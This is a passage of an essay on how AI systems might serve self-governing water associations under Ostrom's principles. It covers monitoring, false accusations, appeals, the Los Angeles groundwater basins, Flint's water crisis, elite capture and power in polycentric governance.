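An AI monitor can detect water theft and earn members' trust without recording everything that happens beside the canal. For example, it could publish the total flow through each stretch every day. If a total did not match the schedule, the AI would show the individual gate readings to the farmers concerned and to a guard elected by the members. This builds on the laboratory finding that information about totals can sustain an agreement, and it keeps minor irregularities from becoming village gossip.

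Its weakness is that a guard could ignore his cousin's gate without anyone else knowing. A rotating pair of members, one from the head of the canal and one from the tail, could therefore inspect all the individual readings each month. Some associations may prefer to publish every reading. Where neighbours can already see one another's gates from the path, publishing the readings reveals little new information and gives each farmer direct evidence that the others are keeping the rules.

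Which instrument the AI uses matters as much as who sees the readings. A flow gauge records only water, while a camera on the same gate also records who visits whom, when a house stands empty and which women walk out alone. If a gauge is enough, the AI should refuse to use a camera. It should delete individual readings at the end of the season unless they bear on an open dispute. It should also refuse requests for data from lenders, tax officials or its own supplier unless the members approve or the law compels it to comply. If the law compels it, the AI should tell the members wherever that is legal.

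The gates of the chairman and the largest landowners should have gauges too. Gauges should also measure the water entering and leaving the whole canal, because watching a few points closely can move the theft elsewhere, as monitoring apparently moved the tree-cutting in Uganda.

Members should keep walking the canal even if the AI detects more than they do. In Ostrom's account, farmers watch partly to reassure themselves that others are obeying the rules, and a person who meets a neighbour at the gate can ask what happened. Patrols also provide the only check on the gauges that does not depend on the AI. But patrols take time, and members may resent repeating a machine's work, so an association may only be able to sustain a short patrol each week.

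### False accusations

The above calculation of the fine assumed that the monitor never accuses an honest player. If it wrongly accuses honest players 5 percent of the time, they also risk being fined, so the fine must be larger to deter the same cheating. The fine multiplied by the difference between a cheater's chance of being accused and an honest player's must exceed 62.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Fine needed (cents) | Average loss to an honest player per round (cents) |
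|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 310 | 15.5 |
| 80 percent | 83 | 4.1 |

An honest player would lose more than a third of the 40.5 cents she gains by cooperating if monitoring were poor, and about a tenth if it were good. Accurate AI monitoring could therefore protect honest people as well as allow lighter fines.

When theft is rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Ostrom estimated that Castellón's irrigators had about 25,000 chances to steal water in a year and took about 200 of them. An AI that caught 80 percent of the thefts and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest actions would report 160 thefts and 248 honest actions. If the village fined a farmer for every report, about three in five fines would be wrong, even though the developer could truthfully advertise that the system was right about 99 percent of honest actions.

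If the guard measures the flow at each flagged gate with a separate instrument, and this check is wrong 5 percent of the time, about 12 false accusations would remain alongside 152 real thefts. The check works only if the two methods fail for different reasons. If weeds under a gate distort both readings, the second repeats the error of the first. The guard must also arrive while there is still something to measure, so the AI should alert him immediately instead of sending a monthly list.

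### Who may punish

The AI should detect and explain possible breaches, and people should decide what to do about them. An association could divide the work as follows:

| Stage | What the AI does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| A reading does not match the schedule | Alerts the guard, and sends the farmer the reading and the rule | The guard measures the flow, and the farmer explains or corrects it |
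| The guard confirms a breach | Records it and gives a reminder without a fine | The farmer accepts the record or disputes it |
| The farmer does it again | Lists the penalties that members have approved and those given in similar cases | A panel of irrigators hears the farmer and sets the penalty |
| The farmer appeals | Gives both sides the same records | People from outside the dispute uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty |

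A serious argument for automatic punishment is that a machine would not favour relatives or fear retaliation. Members of the Ethiopian forest groups appear to have hesitated to punish powerful neighbours, and a panel of irrigators might also excuse the largest landowner. The AI can reduce this problem while leaving penalties to the panel. Because a gauge detects the theft, no neighbour has to inform on another. The AI can also publish the number of confirmed breaches at the head and tail of the canal, and the penalties that followed, so members can see whether the panel is protecting someone.

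An automatic system, however, would enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one, and would have fined everyone who cut poles early at Hirano. If many farmers break the same rule in the same week, the AI should ask the members to reconsider the rule before anyone starts proceedings against the farmers.

The AI should also never shut off a farmer's water as a penalty. In hot weather, a closed gate can kill a crop before anyone hears the farmer's side. The learned manager's exclusions did little lasting harm because its players lost only game money and could rejoin a few rounds later. Members might still authorise the AI in advance to close a gate that is flooding a neighbour's field, since waiting would cause more damage. It would then have to reopen the gate when the danger passed and report what it had done.

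If the supplier receives a share of the fines, it profits from every accusation, including false ones. The association should instead pay it a fixed price and spend the fines on something that does not benefit the guard or the panel, such as canal upkeep.

### How a member appeals

A farmer who thinks the AI is wrong needs to be able to reach a person who can overrule it, at no cost and within days. The association would have to prove the breach, and the penalty would wait until the appeal was over. The farmer would receive the readings, the exact wording of the rule, the gauge's known error and the guard's measurement. Anyone who could not read the file could have a neighbour or the AI read it aloud. Valencia's water court shows that irrigators can themselves hear water disputes quickly.

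At the hearing, the AI would supply records and answer questions about them. It should not recommend a verdict unless the panel has already recorded a provisional view, because busy people may adopt whatever the system suggests. It also should not guess at a farmer's motives from his past behaviour. People who know him should judge whether he meant to steal or fell asleep beside an open gate.

Törnberg proposes similar safeguards for institutions made up of AI agents, including recorded reasons for each decision and independent appeals that can overturn it. He warns that appeals can reproduce the original bias if they are not truly independent, and that agents that appear separate may share an underlying model and the same errors. Asking a second copy of the AI to review the first is therefore a poor appeal, and so is asking a different model to review the same faulty reading. The farmer's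 best evidence will often be physical, such as a hand measurement or a dry field downstream.

A dishonest farmer could also use quick appeals to delay every penalty. A hearing deadline would limit this better than a fee, which would deter poor farmers first.

Members could test the whole arrangement by asking volunteers at the head and tail of the canal to open their gates for a few extra minutes on days that only an auditor knows. If the AI misses more of these breaches at the head, or the guard follows up more of them at the tail, the members have found a bias before anyone loses a harvest because of it. The record of appeals is harder to interpret. Frequent reversals suggest that the accusations are unreliable, but a season without appeals might mean either that the AI is accurate or that farmers have stopped believing they can win. On the Habermolt website, few people corrected what an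 AI had recorded about their views, so the auditor should visit some of the farmers who paid without protest and ask them why.

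## Connecting local bodies to wider ones

A canal association can monitor its own gates and hear appeals, but it has no authority over the towns that share its river. Ostrom's last two principles, recognition by outside authorities and nesting within wider bodies, concern a group's relations with outsiders. An AI serving the association would have to know which matters its members can decide alone, when to raise one with a wider body, and whose instructions to follow if the members and that body disagree.

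### What recognition and nesting require

Governments and courts grant legal recognition, so an AI can only help a group ask for it. The fishers of Port Lameron had workable zones but no legal standing. An AI could have kept maps and records that a licensing officer would accept, and drafted an application for legal status. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's principles to shared data, computing power and AI models, and interprets the seventh as legal recognition of trusts, cooperatives, foundations and licences. Legal form also matters to a canal association, which must be able to sign contracts to hire or dismiss the supplier of its own AI.

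The AI would warn members when a proposed rule exceeded their legal powers. If a ministry or the supplier asked the AI to change how the canal runs, it would show members the request and refuse unless the law gave the sender that power. Members can check their independence by finding out who can alter the AI's settings, because a ministry that can do so without telling them still controls the canal.

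Applying the eighth principle would mean giving each body an AI that answers to that body alone. Along a river, the shared rules in Tang's federation of local AI systems might cover which flow readings pass between canals and how an AI proves which association it works for, but they should not let one AI give orders to another. A canal's AI would normally take a problem to the canal's officers, who would decide whether to raise it with the river board. Members should worry if matters they send to the board never come back, or if several villages' AIs settle something that no meeting has discussed.

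### How the Los Angeles basins limited pumping

The groundwater basins under Los Angeles developed layers like these over about thirty years. *Governing the Commons* describes how state law had encouraged people to overpump. Landowners above a basin had a claim to its water, while cities and water companies could take any surplus. If they spent more than five years openly taking water that was not surplus, they could gain a right superior to the landowners'. Nobody had measured the basins, so nobody knew whether there was a surplus, and lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

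In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers combined. It tried to negotiate a voluntary cut and failed, then sued the other users in 1937. The court asked a state agency to study the basin. In 1943 the agency reported that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep). The basin's safe yield, the average amount replaced each year, was 21,900 acre-feet.

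After the lawsuit, if the users failed to agree, they could no longer keep pumping as before. A judge would decide who lost water, and either the landowners or the cities might bear most of the cut. Within six months the users had drafted an agreement that all but two of the 32 parties signed. Everyone would cut pumping in proportion to past use, whatever the legal basis of their claim. The judge adopted the agreement in 1944 and applied it to the last holdout, a water company, which appealed and lost.

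West Basin was a harder case. Seawater was entering its coastal wells, but many users thought this was a local problem until a 1944 study showed that it threatened the whole basin. Users formed an association, and three of them began a lawsuit that eventually named about 500 parties. In 1952 the court's investigator put the safe yield at 30,000 acre-feet, when users were pumping 90,000. Even supporters of limits opposed a two-thirds cut. A committee of the association's lawyers and engineers sought a reduction of 25 to 30 percent, and wrote an interim agreement under which nobody had to cut until users holding 80 percent of the rights had signed. This threshold protected signatories from saving water only for non-signatories to pump it.

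The inland city of Hawthorne refused to sign the interim agreement and saved at least $100,000 while it was in effect. By 1960 the city was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet more than its allocation. A final judgment bound it to the limits in 1961, 16 years after the lawsuit began. *Dividing the Waters*, William Blomquist's history of the basins, reports that water levels under Hawthorne fell and left it with the highest pumping costs in West Basin. An AI loyal only to Hawthorne might have recommended the same strategy. A good adviser would have shown the city the early saving, the later cost, and what its neighbours were losing.

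Central Basin's users learned from these cases. They paid for a private survey and largely agreed on a settlement before going to court in 1962, and had an interim limit within ten months. Their case cost about $450,000, compared with about $3 million in West Basin. But the earlier settlements had also made Central Basin's problem worse by basing rights on past use, which led pumpers elsewhere to take as much as they could use in case a court later divided their basin too. An AI looking for spillovers would have to consider both where the water flows and how a new rule changes neighbours' incentives.

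### One district for two basins

Courts could limit pumping, but somebody still had to buy water to refill the basins and pay for injecting fresh water along the coast to keep seawater out. No existing agency had suitable powers and boundaries. Pumpers helped draft a 1955 state law that let residents create a replenishment district funded by a tax on pumping. At least 10 percent of local voters had to sign a petition, a state department had to confirm that the area would benefit, and a majority had to approve the district in an election.

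West Basin's users first planned a separate district because they feared that the larger Central Basin would dominate a joint one. But West Basin depended on fresh water flowing underground from Central Basin, and by 1958 heavy pumping had reversed that flow. The Water Replenishment District's *Cost of Service Report for Fiscal Year 2026-27* (2026) describes how West Basin threatened to sue. Central Basin's pumpers preferred to share the cost of a joint district rather than risk a court-ordered cut in pumping. A West Basin negotiator asked for electoral divisions that each included parts of both basins, so that the directors would not split by basin. In 1959 voters approved a single district by 81,719 to 20,860.

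Users in the San Gabriel Valley, upstream of both basins, stayed outside the basins' common body. The downstream users sued them, and a 1965 settlement guaranteed a minimum flow of usable water. An enforceable agreement was therefore enough to connect the valley to the two basins, which did need a common body between themselves.

The Water Replenishment District's *Engineering Survey and Report* (2026) gives figures for West and Central Basins together:

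| | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
| Highest pumping before the limits (sum of each basin's peak) | 353,500 |
| Natural safe yield | 173,400 |
| Basic legal limit on pumping | 281,835 |
| Pumping in 2024–25 | 213,471 |

Pumping has fallen by about 40 percent from its peak but is still 23 percent above the natural yield. The district makes up the difference by adding water to the basins artificially. It plans to add 90,200 acre-feet in 2026–27, all of it recycled if supplies allow. The pumping limits cannot explain the whole fall, because users pumped about 68,000 acre-feet less than the limits allowed. Imported water and the district's charge, now $480 an acre-foot, probably also contributed. There is no similar pair of basins without these institutions to compare against, so how much each institution achieved cannot be determined from these figures.

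The court case also had drawbacks. By 1990 West Basin had only 32 active pumpers, partly because the case, along with urban growth, drove out small users. Seawater that entered during the long litigation remains trapped underground. An AI could have shortened the search through old records, but many pumpers had none. The state addressed this in 1955 by requiring larger pumpers to report how much water they took each year.

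Success also depended on the state of California, which provided courts and technical help and paid a third of the cost of monitoring. Ostrom warned that similar people under a different political regime might have failed. *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California* (Blomquist, 1992) describes how an attempt along the Mojave River to copy the settlement collapsed after ten years and left the pumpers hostile to one another. Blomquist attributes most such failures to imposing a formula or acting before people agreed on the problem. An AI that offered every basin the Raymond agreement would risk both mistakes.

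### A procedure for passing matters up and back

The history of the basins suggests a procedure that combines subsidiarity, the rule that the most local capable body handles a matter, with federation.

1. **Identify the spillover.** The AI estimates who outside the group would gain or lose and how uncertain the estimate is, and lets outsiders challenge it. If the effects stay inside, the group decides.
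2. **Find the smallest body that contains it.** This body must include both those who cause the effect and those who bear it. If none exists, the groups can sign an agreement or create a body for that one purpose.
3. **Negotiate.** Representatives receive the same data and a forecast of what will happen if they fail to agree.
4. **Escalate.** If a deadline passes or serious harm is close, a court or wider body decides the disputed point and nothing else.
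5. **Return the power.** Any emergency power expires on a set date unless the groups renew it. A permanent spillover may need a permanent body, but its members should be able to review its powers.

For example, if a canal association wants to change the order in which its farmers irrigate, its AI can act on the members' vote immediately. If the change would dry out a village downstream, the AI reports the estimated effect to the association's officers, who negotiate with the village. The AI should alert a wider authority directly only if the officers suppress evidence of serious danger to outsiders, or if the members have already told it to or the law already requires it.

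When instructions conflict, the AI follows the body with authority over the question. For instance, a river board may set the canal's total water in a drought, but it cannot tell the association which farmer goes first. If the two disagree about who has authority, the AI follows only undisputed rules until a court that both accept decides, as it would with a disputed vote. Meanwhile, it may pause an action that would cause irreversible harm, but it does not decide which body has authority.

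The smallest body suited to a problem may not be the next level of government up. Smith, Garcia Lozano and Basurto criticise researchers on shared resources for treating scale as a settled hierarchy of nested levels. The Los Angeles district supports their criticism because its border follows neither city limits nor the exact edges of the basins. An AI programmed to pass every problem from village to county to state would have missed this district, even though it worked.

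Returning power has been the hardest step for the basins. Users can go back to court to change the rules, and Blomquist has observed that changes in one basin often spread to others (Maven's Notebook, *The role of adjudications in groundwater governance and management*, 2017). For example, amendments in 2013 and 2014 let West and Central Basin users store water for later. But UCLA notes that the established rights still limit how much water users can store, which may become a serious problem in future droughts. A review date in the original judgments might have made them easier to change, but it might also have made users less willing to sign.

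### When a group's rule harms its own member

Suppose a family tells the police that the association's chairman is stealing water, and the members vote to cut off the family's drinking water. The vote follows the association's rules and harms nobody outside the canal. Checking only for spillovers would leave the decision to the association, so the procedure also needs a minimum set of rights that no group can vote away. The AI would refuse to close the pipe. If members closed it by hand, the AI would give the family the records and help them go to court, but it would not take control of the association.

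Tang cites the political theorist Joan Tronto's view that care can work as a political ideal only where liberal, pluralistic and democratic institutions already guarantee rights and justice. A local AI therefore cannot be the source of those rights. The best source is a national constitution interpreted by independent courts, where such courts exist, because citizens can challenge and amend it. Treaties can add protection when a government is abusing people, though they are often hard to enforce. If both fail, the AI's supplier may be the only one who can set limits. The supplier should publish those limits and let outsiders review them, since a private company would be deciding what villages may not do.

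The floor should also be short. It could cover water to live on, safety from violence, a fair hearing and the freedom to leave. Yudkowsky expected to get several rights wrong in any list he wrote for a powerful AI, and a long list would give objectors many ways to block a group's decisions. If every landowner's claim to groundwater had been absolute, the court could not have made the Raymond Basin's holdout accept a proportional cut. But a short floor leaves some injustices to local politics, including unfair but survivable shares of water.

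### From a village to the planet

In *The Future of the Commons*, the geographer David Harvey objects that lessons from small groups do not carry over to large problems. Most of Ostrom's cases involved only a hundred or so users. A hundred farmers can negotiate over a small river, but Harvey argues that regional acid rain and global warming are different kinds of problems. Good local solutions do not necessarily add up to a good global one, and larger groups need the nested hierarchies that many admirers of local self-government dislike.

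The Los Angeles basins are only a partial answer to this objection. They help supply about 4 million people, but the negotiators were cities, companies and other well owners, and 19 producers took about 85 percent of West Basin's water. The case therefore shows that a few organisations can reach an agreement affecting millions, but it doesn't show that millions can govern themselves as villagers do. The state could also enforce the producers' agreement.

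Elinor Ostrom's reply concerned climate change. In *Nested externalities and polycentric institutions*, she questions the presumption that people must solve a problem with global effects only at the global level, and asks whether decisions at smaller scales have spillovers of their own. A coal plant, for example, warms the planet but also dirties the air of the nearest town, which gives the town a reason to act before any treaty. *Multilevel Governance and Cross-Scale Coordination for Natural Resource Management* reports her argument that small and medium-sized bodies are better at building trust and commitment than a global body working alone. This is a good reason to start locally. But a thousand towns could each reduce their emissions and together still exceed a safe total, so somebody would have to add up the emissions and negotiate further cuts.

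Harvey also gives an example in which a large enough body is not sufficient. Protecting the Amazon's biodiversity may require closing off land, and some may consider it necessary to expel the indigenous people who live there. A body that represented both the forest's inhabitants and everyone who benefits from its species would contain the spillover, but it could still decide to expel the inhabitants. The floor of rights therefore has to apply to wider bodies as well as villages.

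### A danger that one actor can impose on everyone

Local experiments are valuable when other places can survive a failed one. That condition isn't met if a single developer can release an AI system that helps people make a deadly pathogen, or lose control of one that attacks computer systems everywhere. People in a carefully governed village would suffer along with those who took no precautions.

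Whether many centres reduce such a danger depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose three bodies test AI systems, each catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for releasing a system | Dangerous systems that get through |
|---|---|
| One body must approve it | 100 in 1,000 |
| All three bodies must approve it | 1 in 1,000 |
| Approval from any of the three is enough | 271 in 1,000 |

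Three bodies are much safer than one if each can stop a release, but much more dangerous if developers need only the approval of the most lenient. Requiring every approval also blocks more harmless systems. If each body independently rejects 5 percent of them by mistake, together they will block about 14 percent. The safety benefit shrinks if all three use the same tests and miss the same dangers.

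An AI serving a canal's members can refuse to help them create such a threat and can warn a wider authority, but it cannot restrain a laboratory on another continent. This kind of danger affects the whole world, so no smaller body includes everyone at risk, and waiting for negotiations to fail before escalating may take too long. States would have to agree in advance on who can order a pause, on what evidence, and when the pause expires.

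### The dispute over a global AI institution

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. In *Statement*, a response for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but stressed that the urgency requires practical solutions.

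In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports testing and common standards but prefers to build expertise from the bottom up. Few public bodies can test the most advanced systems, so governments risk relying on evidence from the companies they regulate. He would connect national and regional institutes through shared methods, incident reports and controlled access to models. An evaluator in Nairobi might notice a language problem that one in Silicon Valley would miss.

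Komaitis takes internet security as his model. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, response teams formed around different networks and countries, and in 1990 they created a forum to share information. No single body took charge of every incident. The comparison works well for finding and reporting faults but less well for stopping a catastrophe, because those teams could learn from an attack and repair the damage, which may not be possible after a catastrophe. He acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. With so few developers, a network may be less necessary for reaching them but more necessary for checking their claims.

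The two proposals overlap, since the leaders also want scientific expertise in every region and Komaitis also wants common standards. A reasonable combination would leave most testing to many institutes and give one international body only the tasks of verifying results and calling states together. But the proposed institution, as described, could not stop a developer whose government wanted to continue, and neither could a network. The leaders' published list of signatories included nobody from the United States or China, whose companies build many of the most capable models. Hawthorne eventually obeyed because it was a city under California's courts, and no court has comparable power over those two countries.

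### Who settles the last dispute

Adding a higher body to settle disputes raises the question of who settles disputes at that level. If a river board overrules a canal's users, a court may overrule the board, but someone must decide which court has jurisdiction. A defender of aggregation can argue that this chain of authorities has to end in one rule for everybody, and that choosing the rule still means combining everybody's preferences.

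One way to connect local bodies to wider ones is to arrange authority in a circle instead of a hierarchy. In Los Angeles, a court-appointed official monitors the groundwater pumpers, who can ask the court to replace him. The court applies state law, which the legislature can change, and voters choose the legislators. Each can correct another, and none has final authority over everything. This arrangement works only while all of them accept one another's roles, and it doesn't exist between two governments that each claim final authority and share no court.

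Groups can also limit what the shared rule covers. It could specify how to identify the affected parties, which body hears a dispute, what rights no body may remove, and how to change the rule itself. It would not rank harvests against leisure, or one village's way of life against another's. People would still have to aggregate their views to adopt the rule, and Arrow's theorem would still apply if they had to rank several versions. But they would be combining views on a few procedures that they could later amend. The three fishing villages could share such a rule while keeping different harvest limits.

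Even a thin rule influences outcomes. In 1955 West Basin's agreed pumping was about 60,000 acre-feet and Central Basin's was about 110,000. If votes in the joint district had been proportional to pumping, Central Basin would have had 65 percent of them. If each basin had had equal votes, West Basin could have blocked any decision. The choice of voting rule therefore partly determines who gets water, even if the rule is worded neutrally. An AI should show people how each rule would affect them before they adopt one, and leave the choice to them.

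For most matters, a thin rule about who decides is enough, because people can agree on it and still live differently. It is not enough for a danger that everyone shares. If one country accepts a 1 percent chance that an AI system will cause a global catastrophe and another accepts only one in a million, they cannot each have the level of risk they prefer. They need one limit, and setting it means aggregating values by weighing people's fears and hopes against one another. Polycentric institutions can at most confine aggregation to that question, make the decision in public, and keep it open to revision for as long as revision is possible.

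## How polycentric systems fail, and what an AI should watch for

Local associations, a joint board and a court above them can all govern a river and still fail the people who depend on it. McGinnis, a former director of the workshop that the Ostroms founded, gives one of the fullest accounts of why, listing six traps that real polycentric systems tend to fall into. Other critics add that the Ostrom school has paid too little attention to power. An AI that supports such a system would need to notice these failures early and recognise when fixing one would mean taking over.

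### McGinnis's six traps

Structural inequity is first on the list. McGinnis takes it from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, concentrated groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. Suppose a new canal rule would give five farmers at the head of the canal $100 each and cost the other 95 farmers $8 each, a net loss of $260. Fighting over the rule takes a day's work, worth $20, so each of the five gains by turning up, but each of the others would spend $20 to save $8. If an AI cut the cost of objecting to $2, objecting would be worthwhile for any of the 95 who thought their objection had more than a one-in-four chance of stopping the rule. But the five could also use the AI to propose more rules like this one, so cheaper participation would reduce their advantage without removing it.

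Incremental bias arises because many bodies can each block a change. If five bodies must approve a reform and each independently has an 80 percent chance of approving it, the reform passes about a third of the time. Multiple vetoes can stop the release of a dangerous AI system, but they also protect bad rules. McGinnis gives the example of American health care. Many early supporters of Medicare, the federal programme for older people, hoped it would grow to cover everyone. Its unexpected cost turned people against expansion, and groups that already had satisfactory coverage became reluctant to risk that coverage for a simpler system.

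Polycentric systems also grow more complex, because people keep creating new bodies and rules for new problems. Eventually ordinary members cannot work out where to take a complaint, which gives an advantage to those who can. An AI could guide ordinary members through the system, but if it also makes rules almost effortless to draft, people may soon write many more for it to explain.

Two further traps concern coordination. Structural fissures separate whole fields of policy, so that water officials deal with one another but never with health officials. Coordination failures can occur even within one field, since each agency benefits from an orderly river but would rather another did the organising. McGinnis calls this coordination problem the "Achilles' heel" of polycentric governance. The last trap is a lack of normative clarity. The groups in a system pursue different goals, and some cooperate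 to exploit others.

| Trap | Early sign | What the AI can do | Where it would start to rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural inequity | The same few members win most disputes, and the losers stop attending | Notify everyone a proposal affects and help them write objections | Giving the weaker side extra votes |
| Incremental bias | Members keep approving a reform that another body keeps blocking | Publish the reasons for each refusal and suggest a trial with an end date | Starting the reform without the missing approval |
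| Complexity | Most members cannot name the office responsible for a common problem | Explain where to go, and list rules that nobody has used for years | Repealing or merging rules itself |
| Structural fissures | Water decisions keep damaging health, and no meeting discusses both | Give each body the other's figures and propose a joint meeting | Deciding how much illness a larger harvest is worth |
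| Coordination failure | Every association keeps its own limit, but the river keeps falling | Publish the total use and forecast when shortages will begin | Dividing the necessary cuts among the associations |
| Lack of normative clarity | Officials defend the same policy with a different goal each year | Report results against every goal that members have named | Picking one goal and optimising for it |

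These signs can be misleading, because members may stop attending when they are content, and a blocked reform may be a bad one. An AI that watches for problems also influences which ones people notice, so members should choose the warning signs themselves and have an outside auditor look for other signs.

A system can also pass every check one year and decay over the next twenty. *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, a 2023 review by Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues including McGinnis, found evidence linking such systems to both good and bad results, but very little research on how they change. It proposes tracing how results change the conditions that produced them. For example, a well-run canal may raise land prices and attract richer buyers, who then have a reason to rewrite the voting rules. An AI could detect such a sequence if its records covered land sales and votes as well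 as water.

McGinnis is now studying how these systems undermine themselves. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *PG sustainability and distributed stewardship*, he thinks scholars have relied too much on order emerging automatically and neglected every participant's responsibility to maintain it. If a helpful AI reminds the officers, chases late payments and smooths over every quarrel, the association may run well while its members stop feeling responsible for it.

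### The water that nobody was responsible for

In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, a city of about 100,000 people, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began taking it from the Flint River to save money. The city did not add the treatment that keeps pipes from corroding, and lead entered the tap water. The paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha and her colleagues found that the share of young children with raised blood lead levels rose from 2.4 to 4.9 percent. Several authorities shared responsibility. The city ran the treatment plant, a state-appointed manager ran the city, a state agency enforced the federal lead rule, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency oversaw the state agency. State and federal officials spent months in 2015 disagreeing over whether the rule required corrosion treatment, and the city did not return to Detroit's water until that October.

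Overlapping authority does not always end this way. New York City's water system has been an international model for decades. *Breaking bad* compares it with Flint's and traces how a shared structure of federal, state and local government led to opposite results. Flint also suffered from too little local power. In March 2015 its elected council voted 7 to 1 to go back to Detroit's water, but the state's manager refused. Much of the evidence that eventually forced the change came from residents, a local doctor and university researchers, none of whom was officially responsible for the supply.

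In Nepal, people interviewed for *Stakeholder analysis for ‘One Health’ approach to tackle antimicrobial resistance* complained that the country's new federal, provincial and local layers of government had left it unclear who should do what about drug-resistant infections.

An AI could follow complaints to find problems that no institution takes responsibility for. If residents report brown water and two offices each refer them to the other, the AI should ask both to state in writing, by a fixed date, which of them is responsible. If neither accepts, it should help the residents ask a body that can assign responsibility. It should also tell residents immediately what the water readings show and how reliable they are, so that they can stop drinking the water while officials argue. The AI would begin to rule if it shut the plant or decided which office had to pay. Residents who want a faster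 response could authorise the AI in advance to switch to a safe supply when lead passes a set level.

### When local control enriches a few

Elite capture can be hard for higher authorities to detect, because official accounts may show money being sent while nobody checks how much arrives. From 1991 to 1995, Uganda's central government sent grants for primary schools through district administrations. The economists Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson surveyed 250 schools and found that they had received, on average, only 13 percent of the money. Local officials and politicians had captured most of the rest, and schools in better-off communities obtained more of what they were owed.

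The government then began publishing each district's transfers in newspapers, so that head teachers and parents knew what to ask for. By 2001 less than 20 percent was going missing. The government also tightened its financial controls in those years, so publicity may not explain all of the improvement. Capture is not always this severe. Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues estimated that ending elite capture entirely in several Indonesian welfare programmes would raise the welfare gains from them by less than 1 percent, partly because the village elites were only slightly richer than their neighbours.

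Uganda's district officials were part of the state, but a self-governing association with a budget faces a similar danger. Its AI could show every member what each household was due, what it received and how much went to officeholders and their relatives, and should send these figures to everyone at the same time. If a chairman asks to see them first, or to delay them until after an election, that is a warning sign, and the AI should refuse. But the AI would become a ruler if it froze the association's account or redirected payments to the households it thought most deserving.

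Publishing figures also works only if someone dares to act on them, and members of the Ethiopian forest groups may not have dared. Where members are afraid, the AI can help them request an outside audit. If it used its own evidence to dismiss the chairman, whom the members could not remove, they might find the AI even harder to remove.

### Power outside the written rules

Many studies of polycentric governance describe which bodies exist and how they connect, but say little about who gets their way. *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of power. Power by design is the authority that laws and formal rules confer. Pragmatic power belongs to whoever carries out the rules and can apply them strictly, loosely or not at all. Framing power is the ability to shape what people think the problem is. *Commoning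 the governance*, a review of research on shared resources, also finds that the field's leading frameworks largely leave out power.

All three kinds affect the Great Barrier Reef. Australian law, an agreement with the state of Queensland and the reef's World Heritage listing all require its conservation. But officials sympathetic to industry have used their discretion to avoid applying the rules to new and continuing threats. Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media have also presented regulation as an obstacle to economic development, which created public support for repealing related laws on coastal building and land clearing. Someone who read only the formal rules would think the reef was well protected.

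Morrison and colleagues argue that having many institutions can hide this kind of manipulation as well as protect against it. The system may drift, failing to adapt as conditions change, or people may convert it to goals it was not created to serve. In REDD+, a United Nations scheme to reduce deforestation in developing countries, local elites, national governments and foreign "carbon entrepreneurs" bypassed safeguards for indigenous communities and captured rights to forest carbon. But power can also do good. Local organisations used the design of the same scheme to win more secure land tenure for indigenous groups.

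Publishing the totals of breaches and penalties at the head and at the tail of a canal would help members detect pragmatic power. Framing power leaves fewer traces, but one sign of it is a subject that many farmers raise in private and that never reaches an agenda. The AI could report such subjects without naming who raised them.

The AI could also influence decisions through how it frames its forecasts. A forecast titled "What repairs will cost" may lead to a different vote from one titled "What a collapsed bank will cost", even if the figures are identical. Opposing groups should therefore be able to attach their own summaries to the AI's forecasts. If a summary is misleading, the AI would do better to publish it with a correction than to withhold it, because withholding it to protect members would mean deciding what they could hear.

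### Institutions built from older customs

A deeper, anthropological critique questions whether people can design an institution for a purpose at all. In *Reinventing Institutions*, Cleaver (2002) objected that the idea of "crafting" good institutions ignores how haphazardly they form. People assemble them from existing customs, relationships and rules, a process called institutional bricolage. For instance, a women's savings group may also end up collecting the village's water fees. In *Furthering critical institutionalism*, Cleaver and de Koning (2015) explain that such arrangements gain authority by seeming familiar. This helps new rules take hold but also carries old hierarchies into them.

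Cleaver's fieldwork at a village water point in Zimbabwe shows how this can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Women related to the dominant family could negotiate some flexibility in how the rules applied to them. A poor woman quickly paid fees she could not afford, to protect her reputation and her access to water. An AI that checked only the payment records would have counted her as an exemplary member. It would have had a more accurate picture if it had also recorded who asked for exceptions, who received them and who never asked.

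New technology can make such inequalities harder to discuss. Any farmer can divert water from an unlined earth canal with a barrier of mud, but a concrete-lined canal needs a gate, and probably a gatekeeper. Members of a farmer-managed irrigation system in Morocco wanted to preserve social harmony, so they proposed new technologies instead of arguing openly about their conflicting interests. Cleaver and de Koning note that these choices were still highly political, because each technology made some decisions possible and ruled out others.

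An AI scheduler could become the most convenient device of this kind. Neighbours who disagreed about who deserved more water could ask it to "optimise the rotation" and avoid the argument. The AI should therefore notice when a request for a technical solution comes soon after a quarrel. It should respond with several drafts for the meeting to choose from, as it would to a request for "a fairer schedule". Some associations may still prefer a quiet technical compromise to a public fight, which is reasonable if members know they are making that choice.

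Bricolage also makes it risky to abolish an institution that seems to be failing. A water users' association in the Peruvian Andes did not do its job of managing water, yet it lasted and remained influential because it served other local purposes. An AI that judged the association only on its water management might recommend abolishing it, even though its members valued it. Before listing an institution as redundant, the AI should ask the people who use it what it does for them.

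### When the group is the oppressor

An institution can be unjust even when it works exactly as its members intend. In the first half of the twentieth century, white homeowners in many American cities signed covenants that kept Black families from buying or living in their neighbourhoods. These groups met most of Ostrom's principles. The signatories knew who belonged, agreed on the rules together, watched for breaches and could sue violators in courts that recognised the agreements. The families they excluded had no say because they were not members. An AI that helped the homeowners keep records and detect breaches would have strengthened segregation.

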